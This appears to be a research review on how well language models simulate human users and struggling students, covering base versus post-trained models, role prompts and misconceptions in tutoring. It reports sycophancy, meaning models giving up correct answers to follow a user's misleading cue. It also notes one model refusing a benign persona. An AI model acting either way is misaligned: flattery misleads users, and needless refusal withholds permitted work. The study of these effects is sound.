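Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. They had each model write a person's next message, then measured how closely the spread of generated messages matched that of real ones, where 1 means the two are indistinguishable. They report this measure for three of the collections. On those, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and post-trained models scored substantially lower.

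The gap was much narrower for what people do in a conversation, such as requesting something or supplying a detail, and the order in which they do it. For sequences of three such acts, two of the three larger base models were closer to people than their post-trained versions were, one of them only very slightly. In the third pair, the post-trained model was slightly closer.

Their travel-planning conversations show something close to the efficiency half of competency bias. The simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, and the travel assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model's traveller both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model's traveller replied that it was good and immediately asked for places that were "COVID friendly" and had outdoor seating. Across models, the post-trained travellers expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message,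 compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, because post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to detect.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's influence inside the model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a post-trained model, reflect twice on each of 720 conversations between people and chatbots, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. At the start of each reflection, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average for the assistant's side from the average for the user's side and called the resulting direction the user role vector.

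They also extracted directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Most pointed modestly away from the user direction, and "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" did so most strongly. Adding the user role vector to the model's activations as it writes (steering) made its messages shorter and more casual.

In the most relevant test, a model played a confused student in maths tutoring. Jeong and colleagues had another model label the messages of real and simulated students.

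| Share of student messages that show | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated student made slightly more mistakes than real students, so counting mistakes alone would not have revealed a problem. But it hardly ever misunderstood anything, and it asked for clarification twice as often as they did. Strong steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate but pushed doubt and mistakes well above the rates for real students.

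Even the strongest steering only slightly improved the simulated students' similarity to real ones, from 2.61 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale scored by an automatic judge. All of the gain came from writing style, not from how the student approached the problem. Without steering, a prompt with a detailed profile of the individual student and the length of their messages scored 3.50. When Jeong and colleagues combined such profiles with strong steering, the scores fell because the general "user" direction obscured the individual student.

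Steering made misunderstandings about five times as common, so the post-trained model had kept some ability to express confusion that it doesn't normally use, as the suppression explanation predicts. But the steering direction comes from a post-trained model. Without the same measurements on its base version, we can't tell whether post-training moved the model away from the user role.

### Which mistakes students make

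The most direct comparison on student errors gives the suppression explanation little support. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. For each question, the study correlated the probabilities a model gave to the three wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. When models picked among lettered options, the average correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 for the five larger models in the paper's table. Instruction-tuned versions generally correlated better with students than base versions did, particularly among larger models.

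This measure leaves out the correct answer, so it shows which mistakes a model favours but not how often it makes them. Post-training could remove most of a model's errors and still make the mixture of those that remain more student-like. The derivation in the previous section predicts no change in the mixture if all errors earn the same reward, so the improvement needs another cause, perhaps that tuned models are better at reading lettered questions. The correlations are also noisy, since each is based on only three wrong options.

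Liu and colleagues then examined the questions that models got wrong. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, got 1,781 wrong and chose the students' most popular wrong answer in 51.6% of those cases. The largest, with 72 billion, got 435 wrong and chose the most popular wrong answer in 59.3% of those. Picking a wrong answer at random would match the students' choice 33% of the time. Greater knowledge therefore removed most of the errors without making the rest less like students'.

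Knowledge does seem to make models worse at simulating students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated students at four skill levels to estimate item difficulty, and reports that most models with weaker mathematics produced better simulations than stronger ones. This fits the entanglement explanation, but models that are weak at mathematics may also have had less post-training on it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of post-training.

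Kang and colleagues, who otherwise argue for base models, accept part of the entanglement explanation. They write that base and post-trained models both struggle to "unknow" things when they simulate a less knowledgeable person. They say base models reproduce many typical false beliefs and faulty methods, but usually less often than people do, though they give no figures. If they are right, a base model is already too competent, and post-training makes the problem worse. The Olmo 3 results on school mathematics are consistent with this, since later training mostly made the model use knowledge it already had.

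Evidence from further training is also mixed. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human experiments, predicted people's behaviour better, even on new tasks. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that simulated users trained from base models generally beat those trained from instruction-tuned ones. Together, these results suggest that further training can recover human behaviour, but that post-training makes this harder.

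It is harder to train a misconception into a model without damaging its other skills. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned a student's misconception also got worse at solving problems correctly, because they applied the wrong rule where it didn't belong. A child with a faulty subtraction rule can still add, so although training can bring errors back, as the suppression explanation predicts, it does not easily reproduce a particular child's mix of knowledge and gaps. By contrast, *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes prompted simulators abandoning a misconception at any corrective cue and working out the answer from their own knowledge.

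### Base models follow role instructions less well

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, which makes it hard to test the effect of post-training by telling a base model and its post-trained version to act as a weak student and comparing their errors. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model treating an instruction as text to complete. Asked to answer as a struggling third-grader, a base model might write more instructions or invent another pupil. If it does answer and gets the problem wrong, it may be simulating the child or just failing at the task. A post-trained model understands the request better, and this advantage could hide a real loss in how human its answers are.

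Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found both effects. They had 45 models predict how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every option is equally popular and 100 is perfect. Among models with more than ten billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions consistently scored higher than the base versions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning.

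Tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt where opinions varied. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuned models following the task better but spreading their answers too narrowly. They also tested the two kinds of model differently, reading the base models' probabilities for each option directly but asking the tuned models to write out percentages, because tuned models do better that way. Predicting that 30% of people will choose option B is also a different skill from answering as one of those people. A model could correctly estimate how many children will write 351 and still write 251 when told to answer as such a child.

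Base models are very sensitive to prompt format. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with the beginning of a data field, so that the model only had to fill in the decision. With simpler endings, the probability that base models gave to any valid decision fell from about 90% to below 10%. The researchers therefore checked whether format explained their main result. The base versions still won by 5 to 1 when both versions received identical plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received chat formatting.

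Binz and colleagues largely avoided the problem, because their models only had to continue a transcript, which is what base models learn to do. They also left out the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get, after finding that those models predicted people better without it. So the unfamiliar format doesn't explain the base models' advantage over post-trained models in Psych-201.

The same approach would work for novices' errors. Researchers could take a half-finished worksheet on which a child has already made the same subtraction mistake several times, and give it to a base model and to its versions after each stage of post-training. For the next problem, they would compare the probability each version assigns to the answer that repeats the mistake with the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If the base model favoured the wrong answer and later versions did not,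 the first version to favour the correct answer would show which stage suppressed the mistake. If the base model already favoured the correct answer, post-training could not be the main cause. Researchers could run this test on Olmo 3's intermediate versions, but nobody seems to have done so.

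## What happens when a prompt asks for a weak student

The simplest way to ask a model to simulate a novice is to describe one in the prompt, giving a role, an age, a school year or a level of ability before the question. Li and colleagues, for example, told models "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency" and asked them to answer US medical licensing exam questions step by step.

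A label like "weak student" doesn't specify which facts the student has forgotten or which wrong rule they follow. The model has to fill in those details while still having everything it needs to answer correctly. In a reading test, the prompt contains the whole passage. In a maths problem, the model still has the method, and an instruction to work step by step encourages it to use that method.

Asking a model to act as a weak student can change how its answers sound without making them less accurate. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven models 100 maths word problems, with prompts that described either a strong or a weak middle-school pupil. OpenAI's o1 got 99.0% right both without a persona and as the weak pupil. Yet GPT-4o rated the contrast between the reasoning of o1's strong and weak pupils at 2.7 on a scale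 from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). The weak pupil typically hesitated and made slips, then corrected them and reached the right answer.

Their prompts were long because, in early trials, one-sentence prompts for a pupil with above-average maths ability and for one with below-average ability produced identical output.

Occasionally a label leads to a refusal instead. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model HER-32B sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups.

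### Real and simulated pupils in Norway

Balog and Bakken could check their simulated fifth-graders against real children. The 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged 8 to 11, chose what to read from 156 texts and gave 71,789 answers to 750 multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions. Balog and Bakken split the school classes into two halves. The 1,198 pupils in one half were the target, and comparing them with the other half showed how much two groups of real pupils differ. For every target pupil, a simulated pupil answered the same questions.

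| | Mean accuracy | Divergence from the target pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Target pupils | 68.7% | – |
| Other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the full distributions of individual scores. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

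All six models scored 27 to 30 points above the pupils, and the more capable model from each company scored further above them than the cheaper one. When Balog and Bakken wrote the whole prompt in Norwegian for two of the models, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so language wasn't the reason for the gap.

Random guessing came closer to the pupils' score distribution than any model did, although its average was 31 points too low. Guessers' scores varied, and some overlapped with those of weak pupils, while the models' scores bunched near 100%. Some of this bunching came from the design, which gave every simulated pupil the same description, so only chance could make one weaker than another. But that doesn't explain why the models' average was so high.

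The questions that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for real pupils. When the pupils were split into two halves, the halves' success rates on each question had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between models and pupils was 0.24 to 0.33. Random guessing again did better, at 0.41, presumably because of the question formats. A guesser does badly on checkbox questions, which count as correct only if every box is right, and pupils also found those hardest.

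Balog and Bakken then tried two cruder ways of lowering the scores, using Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. One was a prompt describing a "below-average" reader who gets about two in three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. The prompt barely changed Llama's lead over the pupils, which went from 27.9 points to 27.7. Gemini came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, and its divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.106. Its order of difficulty also moved closer to theirs, as the rank correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.32 (1 would mean the same order).

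So a plain request to do worse has a large effect on some models. But this prompt included a target score, which a developer would normally know only after testing real pupils.

For the other control, Balog and Bakken reused each model's ordinary answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average matched. This changed about 29% of Llama's correct answers. The averages then agreed to within 0.1 points, and the divergence fell to about 0.1 for both models. However, the rank correlation with real difficulty dropped to 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemini. (The ordinary correlation fell much less, from 0.24 to 0.22 for Llama, perhaps because a few questions that it nearly always missed still stood out.) Their own remedy instead restricts the information, by simulating a reader who remembers only a few facts from the text.

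### Why matching the average is not enough

Random flips are equally likely on easy and hard questions. Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and real pupils get 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Model told to act as a pupil | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Same model, with a third of its correct answers spoiled at random | 66% | 64% | 65% |

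The last row has the right average, but an exam board relying on it would conclude that the two kinds of question are about equally hard.

An average also doesn't show which pupils get a question wrong. Exams are meant to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, so exam boards look at each question's discrimination, meaning how strongly a right answer correlates with a high overall score. If every simulated pupil has the same 65% chance of answering each question correctly, no question discriminates.

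It also matters which wrong answers a simulated class gives. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reproduces a question from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States. Eighth-graders had to work out how much 217 would increase if a 5 replaced the 1. Of the pupils tested, 72% chose the right answer, 40. Another 12% chose 4, which ignores place value, 11% chose 44, and 3.5% chose 400. A simulated class could get the same 72% right while everyone else chose 400, and a teacher who practised on it would prepare for a mistake few real pupils make.

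### Weak students who score no worse

The Norwegian result comes from one children's reading test, on which the models would score almost perfectly anyway. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on harder material, using 667 questions from medical licensing exams, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and over 2,700 from the two halves of the SAT, the US college admission test.

They first compared what models and people find hard, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

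P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two answers. Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for that class. The rank correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for humans was only 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT maths, the highest of the four.

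The models were then given roles as weak, average and strong students. On the medical exam, 12 of the 21 models scored higher as weak students than with no role. GPT-4.1 did so on all four exams. On average across the models, the weak role lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on the Cambridge questions and by almost nothing on the other three exams. The largest single drop was from 77.5% to 72.0%, for Llama 2 13B on the medical exam.

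Models that already made many mistakes hardly responded either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, went from 63.2% to 62.8% on the Cambridge questions. Li and colleagues kept the prompts short to see how the models would respond to a bare description, and they included no examples of students' errors.

Many of the same researchers repeated the test on the Cambridge questions with twice as many models. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to answer as test-takers of low, medium and high proficiency. Only eight models put the three roles in the right order of accuracy. Three scores can fall in six orders, so about seven of the 42 would get it right by chance. On average, models were 0.56 percentage points more accurate in the high role than in the low role. In the Psych-201 experiments, telling a model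 about a participant's age and background also hardly changed its predictions.

Chen and colleagues also used the models' answers to estimate how well each question discriminates. Pooled across all models and roles, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the real values, too weak for setting exams. Most of that signal came from differences between models rather than between roles, so a weaker model was a better stand-in for a weaker candidate than a strong model told to act as one.

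### Roles change difficulty ratings more than answers

An exam board could skip the role play and ask a model how hard a question is. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. Assigning a single role could raise or lower the correlation unpredictably, but averaging each model's ratings across all four prompts (no role, weak, average and strong) raised it to 0.35 overall, and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5.

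Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out noise, not to successful simulation. The rating scale may also have helped. Models could rate the SAT questions only as easy, medium or hard, so an average of four ratings makes finer distinctions than a single rating. The gains were largest on those questions, at 0.09 and 0.10, compared with 0.03 on the medical exam. Averaging four ratings from the same plain prompt would show whether the roles contribute anything.

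Assigning a role does seem to change a model's difficulty ratings. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a weak-student role raised GPT-4.1's F1 score for identifying hard questions from 0.189 to 0.575. A high F1 score means that a model labels most of the hard questions as hard and few others. For most models, though, the same role lowered the score for easy questions, and the overall benefits were small and mixed. GPT-4.1 can evidently use the role when it judges how hard a question would be, even though the role didn't make it fail any more questions in Li and colleagues' tests.

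### Models that overshoot

Some models do get worse on request, but it is hard to predict by how much. Srivatsa and colleagues gave 11 models 489 NAEP questions in maths and reading, for grades 4, 8 and 12. They set each question's difficulty from the share of real pupils who got it right, then used the Rasch model to place each language model on the pupils' scale. An average pupil is at the 50th percentile. These are some of the results for fourth-grade reading:

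| Model | Percentile with no grade mentioned | Percentile when asked to match an average fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.2 | 5.2 |

With grade prompts, Qwen2.5 went from scoring above nearly every pupil to scoring below nearly every pupil. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, also fell below the average pupil. Across all 11 models, grade prompts brought the average percentile closer to 50 in every subject and grade, but it was still 15 to 31 points away. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every subject and grade.

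The prompt's wording made a large difference. Telling a model to act as an average pupil in a given grade moved its percentile by less than 10 points on average, while the most detailed prompt moved it by 17 to 32 points. The detailed prompt told the model to decide first whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to pick the most plausible wrong answer. The model then predicts how pupils would answer and no longer has to fail at the question itself. However, the larger shift did not always bring models closer to the average pupil. In eighth-grade maths, the detailed prompt left them 38 points away, compared with 32 for the simple one.

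Scoring at exactly the 50th percentile would not by itself make a model a good stand-in. Once the question difficulties are fixed, a Rasch estimate of ability depends only on how many questions the test-taker gets right. A model that missed only the easiest questions would get the same percentile as one that missed only the hardest, provided both missed the same number.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues found similarly uneven results with a much more forceful prompt. It listed four difficulties, such as careless arithmetic and low confidence, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In a further test, they asked each model to check whether its answer fitted the pupil and then revise it.

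| Model | No persona | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5%, but in these results accuracy fell by 12 to 29 points for four of the seven models. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that models cannot underperform when told to.

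The study also doesn't show that models underperform realistically. It was designed to test whether they follow such instructions and had no real pupils for comparison, so it gives no reason to think Claude's 27% is more realistic than its 74%. Small additions to the prompt changed the results. Showing Claude an example of a weak pupil's wrong answer raised its accuracy as a weak pupil from 74% to 93%, and mentioning the pupil's race raised it to between 88% and 90%.

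### Where role prompts seem to work

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. In 1,296 trials, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the side of a child aged one to six in a conversation with a parent. The conversations contained classic tests of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often answer "drawer", and most children answer correctly from about age four.

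The simulated children's answers generally became more accurate with age, and their language became more complex. A simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!" But GPT-4 often gave the right answer about Maxi even as a one-year-old. A simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that children of that age may not understand that other people have different beliefs. *Developing ChatGPT's Theory of Mind* describes a similar error. Asked how a three-year-old would answer a false-belief question, ChatGPT wrongly said the child would understand it, though it did better when told to pretend to be three.

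Milička and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt for getting a model to simulate a child. One stated the child's age. Another first asked the model to explain what psychologists know about children's understanding of other minds. The third began with about 100 lines of real conversation with a child and never mentioned age. They judged the transcripts most effective overall, although GPT-4 was too accurate with them and did best when it explained the psychology first. The overall result fits the idea that models infer who is speaking from the preceding text, and may do this better than they follow a label such as an age.

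The simulation is easier here than on an exam. Psychologists have written a great deal about these tests, including the age at which children fail them and the wrong answer they give. Milička and colleagues think the tests were probably in the models' training data. A model can therefore write "drawer" by drawing on descriptions of three-year-olds giving that answer. A weak medical student can make many different mistakes, few of which anyone has written down.

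The measure was also more lenient. Milička and colleagues looked for a rise in accuracy with age and compared it with published research, but didn't give the same conversations to real children. They also excluded answers that named neither of the two expected places or objects from their accuracy scores. A model could pass such a test while being too accurate at every age. But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also checked only whether stronger roles scored higher, and their models did little better than chance. The familiar task and the much wider gap in ability between a one-year-old and a six-year-old probably helped too.

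*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the title of Milička and colleagues' paper a "semantic shortcut". Under this framework, abilities belong to the simulated character, and a model can produce characters with different abilities. Whether abilities belong to the model or the character, the practical question is whether a character described as weak makes a weak student's mistakes.

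Later work on simulated children has not filled the gap in measurement. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) checked its simulated children against linguistic criteria and expert judgement, which can show whether they sound like children but not whether they fail the questions that real children fail. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) criticizes research on simulated people for rarely covering children's thinking and for lacking calibration against psychological tests.

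The best recent evidence in favour of role prompts comes from *Take Out Your Calculators*, which compared simulated classrooms with real results on 631 NAEP maths questions. Each simulated pupil had a grade and one of NAEP's four achievement levels, with 25% of the class below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. The correlation between the simulated and real shares of correct answers reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Asking models directly how many pupils would get a question right worked less well. Giving the simulated pupils varied first names improved the predictions, though it is unclear why.

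Several things could explain why these classrooms did much better than the Norwegian ones. The prompts drew on NAEP's descriptions of what pupils at each level can do, and they varied from pupil to pupil. The models were also weaker. Gemma 2 9B, which gets 72% of the questions right by itself, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5 32B, which gets 93% right. Some of the signal may come from questions that are hard for the model itself. That can't be the only factor, since Llama 3 8B gets 81% right, fewer than Qwen, but reached only 0.42 to 0.44.

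Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If a simulated class scored 20 points too high on every question, its correlation with the real class would still be 1. That would be good enough for an exam board that only wants to rank new questions by difficulty, but a trainee teacher needs an individual simulated pupil to get a particular problem wrong in a way that a real pupil would.

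## Why simulated mistakes disappear during a conversation

A simulated pupil has to make the right mistake and keep making it after the teacher responds. A child with Raphael's faulty rule is unlikely to stop using it when told to try again, because that remark explains nothing about the method. But simulated pupils usually correct themselves after almost any reply, including one that misdiagnoses the error.

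### Three ways of saying that an answer is wrong

Do, Sonkar and Sachan measured this in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*. They drew about 1,000 problems each from two datasets, Malrule and Eedi. Malrule pairs mathematics problems with known wrong rules and the answers those rules produce. Eedi consists of real multiple-choice questions, with labels for the misconceptions behind the wrong options.

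For each problem, the prompt told the model that it was a student learning maths, gave it the wrong answer as its own, and said that it believed this answer was correct. The prompt didn't mention the misconception, so the model could infer it only from the answer. A teacher then commented on the answer and asked what the student now thought.

Suppose the student answers 63 to 182 − 125, which is Raphael's mistake again. Targeted feedback addresses the actual misconception, here by explaining why swapping the digits in a column is wrong. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake of the same general type, such as lining up the columns wrongly. Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" None of the feedback reveals the answer.

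If the student's new answer is correct, the researchers count a flip. They combine the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback (F_T, F_M and F_G) into a Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A student who corrected the answer 80% of the time after targeted feedback and 10% of the time after either of the other two kinds would score 0.70. On Malrule, Llama-3.3-70B had flip rates of 0.91 after targeted feedback and 0.89 and 0.73 after the other two. Its score is therefore 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2, or 0.10, the highest of the seven models on that dataset.

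| Flip rates on Malrule | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

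On Eedi, no model scored above 0.11.

Even a score of 0.10 overstates how much Llama-3.3-70B responded to the teacher's diagnosis. It flipped only two percentage points more often when the teacher's comment described the right misconception than when it described the wrong one. The other 0.08 comes from flipping more often after a detailed comment than after a bare "try again", whichever mistake the comment described.

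Do and colleagues also tried a reflective prompt, which told the model to consider whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem. Llama-3.3-70B's score on Malrule rose from 0.10 to 0.14. But its flip rate stayed at 0.91 after targeted feedback and 0.89 after misaligned feedback, and fell only after generic feedback, to 0.66. The model therefore flipped slightly less often after a bare "try again", but was no better at distinguishing relevant feedback from irrelevant feedback. The Qwen and GPT-OSS models still scored 0.02 or below on both datasets.

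### Solving the problem again

A score near zero means only that the student responds similarly to all three kinds of feedback. A stubborn student who never changed an answer would also score zero, so the flip rates matter too. Qwen3-4B reached the correct answer 92% of the time after hearing only that its answer was wrong, so it must have solved the problem using its own knowledge.

In one example, Qwen3-80B-Thinking played a student who had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative. The targeted comment pointed this out, while the misaligned comment warned against splitting the expression inside the bars. After the misaligned comment, the simulated student said it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, even though that comment hadn't mentioned this.

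The models rarely just gave in with a reply like "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57." They usually explained the correction and connected it to the feedback, even when the feedback was irrelevant. This is a particular problem for teacher training, because a trainee who had misdiagnosed the child's mistake would hear a convincing account of how their explanation helped.

To test whether the models dropped the misconception because they had never committed to it, Do and colleagues asked them to explain the wrong answer in one sentence before the teacher commented. Several models, particularly the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception but still abandoned it after the feedback. The extra step made some weaker models less stable, and Qwen3-4B more often became confused or gave a different wrong answer.

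No real students took this test, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Some students do find their own mistake when told to try again, especially if it was a slip, but it is hard to believe that over 90% would do so if they had a stable misconception.

Longer conversations produce a similar recovery. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) assigned misconceptions to a student played by GPT-5-mini and had smaller models tutor it for five turns. Without tutoring, the student solved a separate check problem only 6.6% of the time, so it could maintain the misconception when nobody challenged it. After tutoring, it succeeded 81.3% of the time according to a language-model judge whose decisions closely matched those of human raters. Its success rate was still 42.1% under the strictest scoring, which required an exact match to the expected answer.

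A good simulated student should recover after good tutoring, so Lee and colleagues also gave some tutors the wrong diagnosis. Students succeeded 80.8% of the time with these tutors, 76.6% with tutors given the right diagnosis, and 78.5% with tutors given none. None of these differences was statistically significant. The students may recover whatever the tutor says, or the tutors may have ignored the diagnosis and taught the same way each time. Do and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by writing feedback to address a particular misconception and giving it directly to the student.

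### Replaying Raphael's lapses

Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils' conversations with real teachers instead of single scripted comments. They used 130 transcripts from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, containing 3,339 utterances by the simulated pupils. Besides Raphael, the pupils were a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and a fifth-grader who identifies a mystery powder by checking every property even when fewer would be enough.

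The ideal student in Do and colleagues' test corrects the mistake after a relevant explanation. Raphael's profile instead requires him to return to his own method on the next problem, though he may follow a teacher's directions for a moment, because the exercise is meant to draw out his thinking.

Human annotators marked where simulated pupils departed from their profiles. Xu and colleagues then distinguished knowledge leakage from metacognition leakage, which includes learning from the teacher when the profile rules that out.

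| Simulated pupil | Utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade addition | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Raphael | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Fifth-grade science | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Knowledge leakage was about five times as common as self-awareness leakage for all three pupils. The teachers may have asked fewer questions that invited self-awareness, so the difference doesn't mean that models find it easier to hide. The first-grader is a partial exception to the general pattern of too much competence, since the two kinds of leakage together make up less than half of her violations.

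To see what sets off a leak, Xu and colleagues took cases from the Raphael and science conversations and replayed them. They gave each model the teacher's last remark before the leak, with the earlier conversation presented in one of four ways. These are the results for GPT-5.3-chat, which had played both pupils originally:

| What the model received | Raphael | Fifth-grade science |
|---|---|---|
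| The teacher's question alone, reworded if necessary | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, copied into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model writing all the pupil's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The percentages show how often the model violated the profile again. Most of the other models also had their lowest rate on the single question, so a developer who tests a simulated pupil with isolated questions will probably miss some of its failures.

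These figures are not base rates, because Xu and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. In the original transcripts, about 14% of Raphael's utterances were violations, and even that figure is inflated because every transcript had at least one.

Choosing failed cases probably exaggerates the effect of conversation history too. Replaying the whole conversation recreates the exact circumstances in which the model failed, and asking the question alone removes them, so some drop would be likely even if long conversations did no harm in general. In the newly generated conversations, which are a fairer comparison, the rate was only 8 points higher than for the single question with Raphael and 12 points higher in science. The sample may also be small, since the percentages would fit as few as 20 Raphael cases and 17 science cases, each run three times.

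Xu and colleagues suggest that in a long conversation, keeping the misconception conflicts with responding well to the teacher. Earlier violations could also contribute. The transcripts contained nearly four each on average, so a replayed history may already show Raphael reasoning correctly, and the model may continue in the same way.

### Deferring to the teacher

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe, could explain why a simulated student gives up its answer when a teacher objects. But sycophancy alone can't produce the right answer, so the model also needs to know how to solve the problem. A sycophantic model that couldn't subtract would replace 351 with another wrong number.

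Post-training seems to make models much more responsive to such cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as the user's remark that the answer is probably C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 times, and the post-trained version about 5,950 times.

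In four of the five model families tested, the base model followed the cues at most 4% as often as its post-trained version. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 5,580 switches before post-training and about 3,680 after. This might be because its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter and write some of its pretraining data.

Gupta and colleagues also followed one family, OLMo-2, through its training stages. On questions the model could answer correctly without a cue, the base model followed the cue 5.3% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 57.7%. No later stage changed this rate as much. Instruction tuning, rather than preference tuning, was therefore the main cause in this family, and it also accounted for most of the lost variety in Olmo 3.

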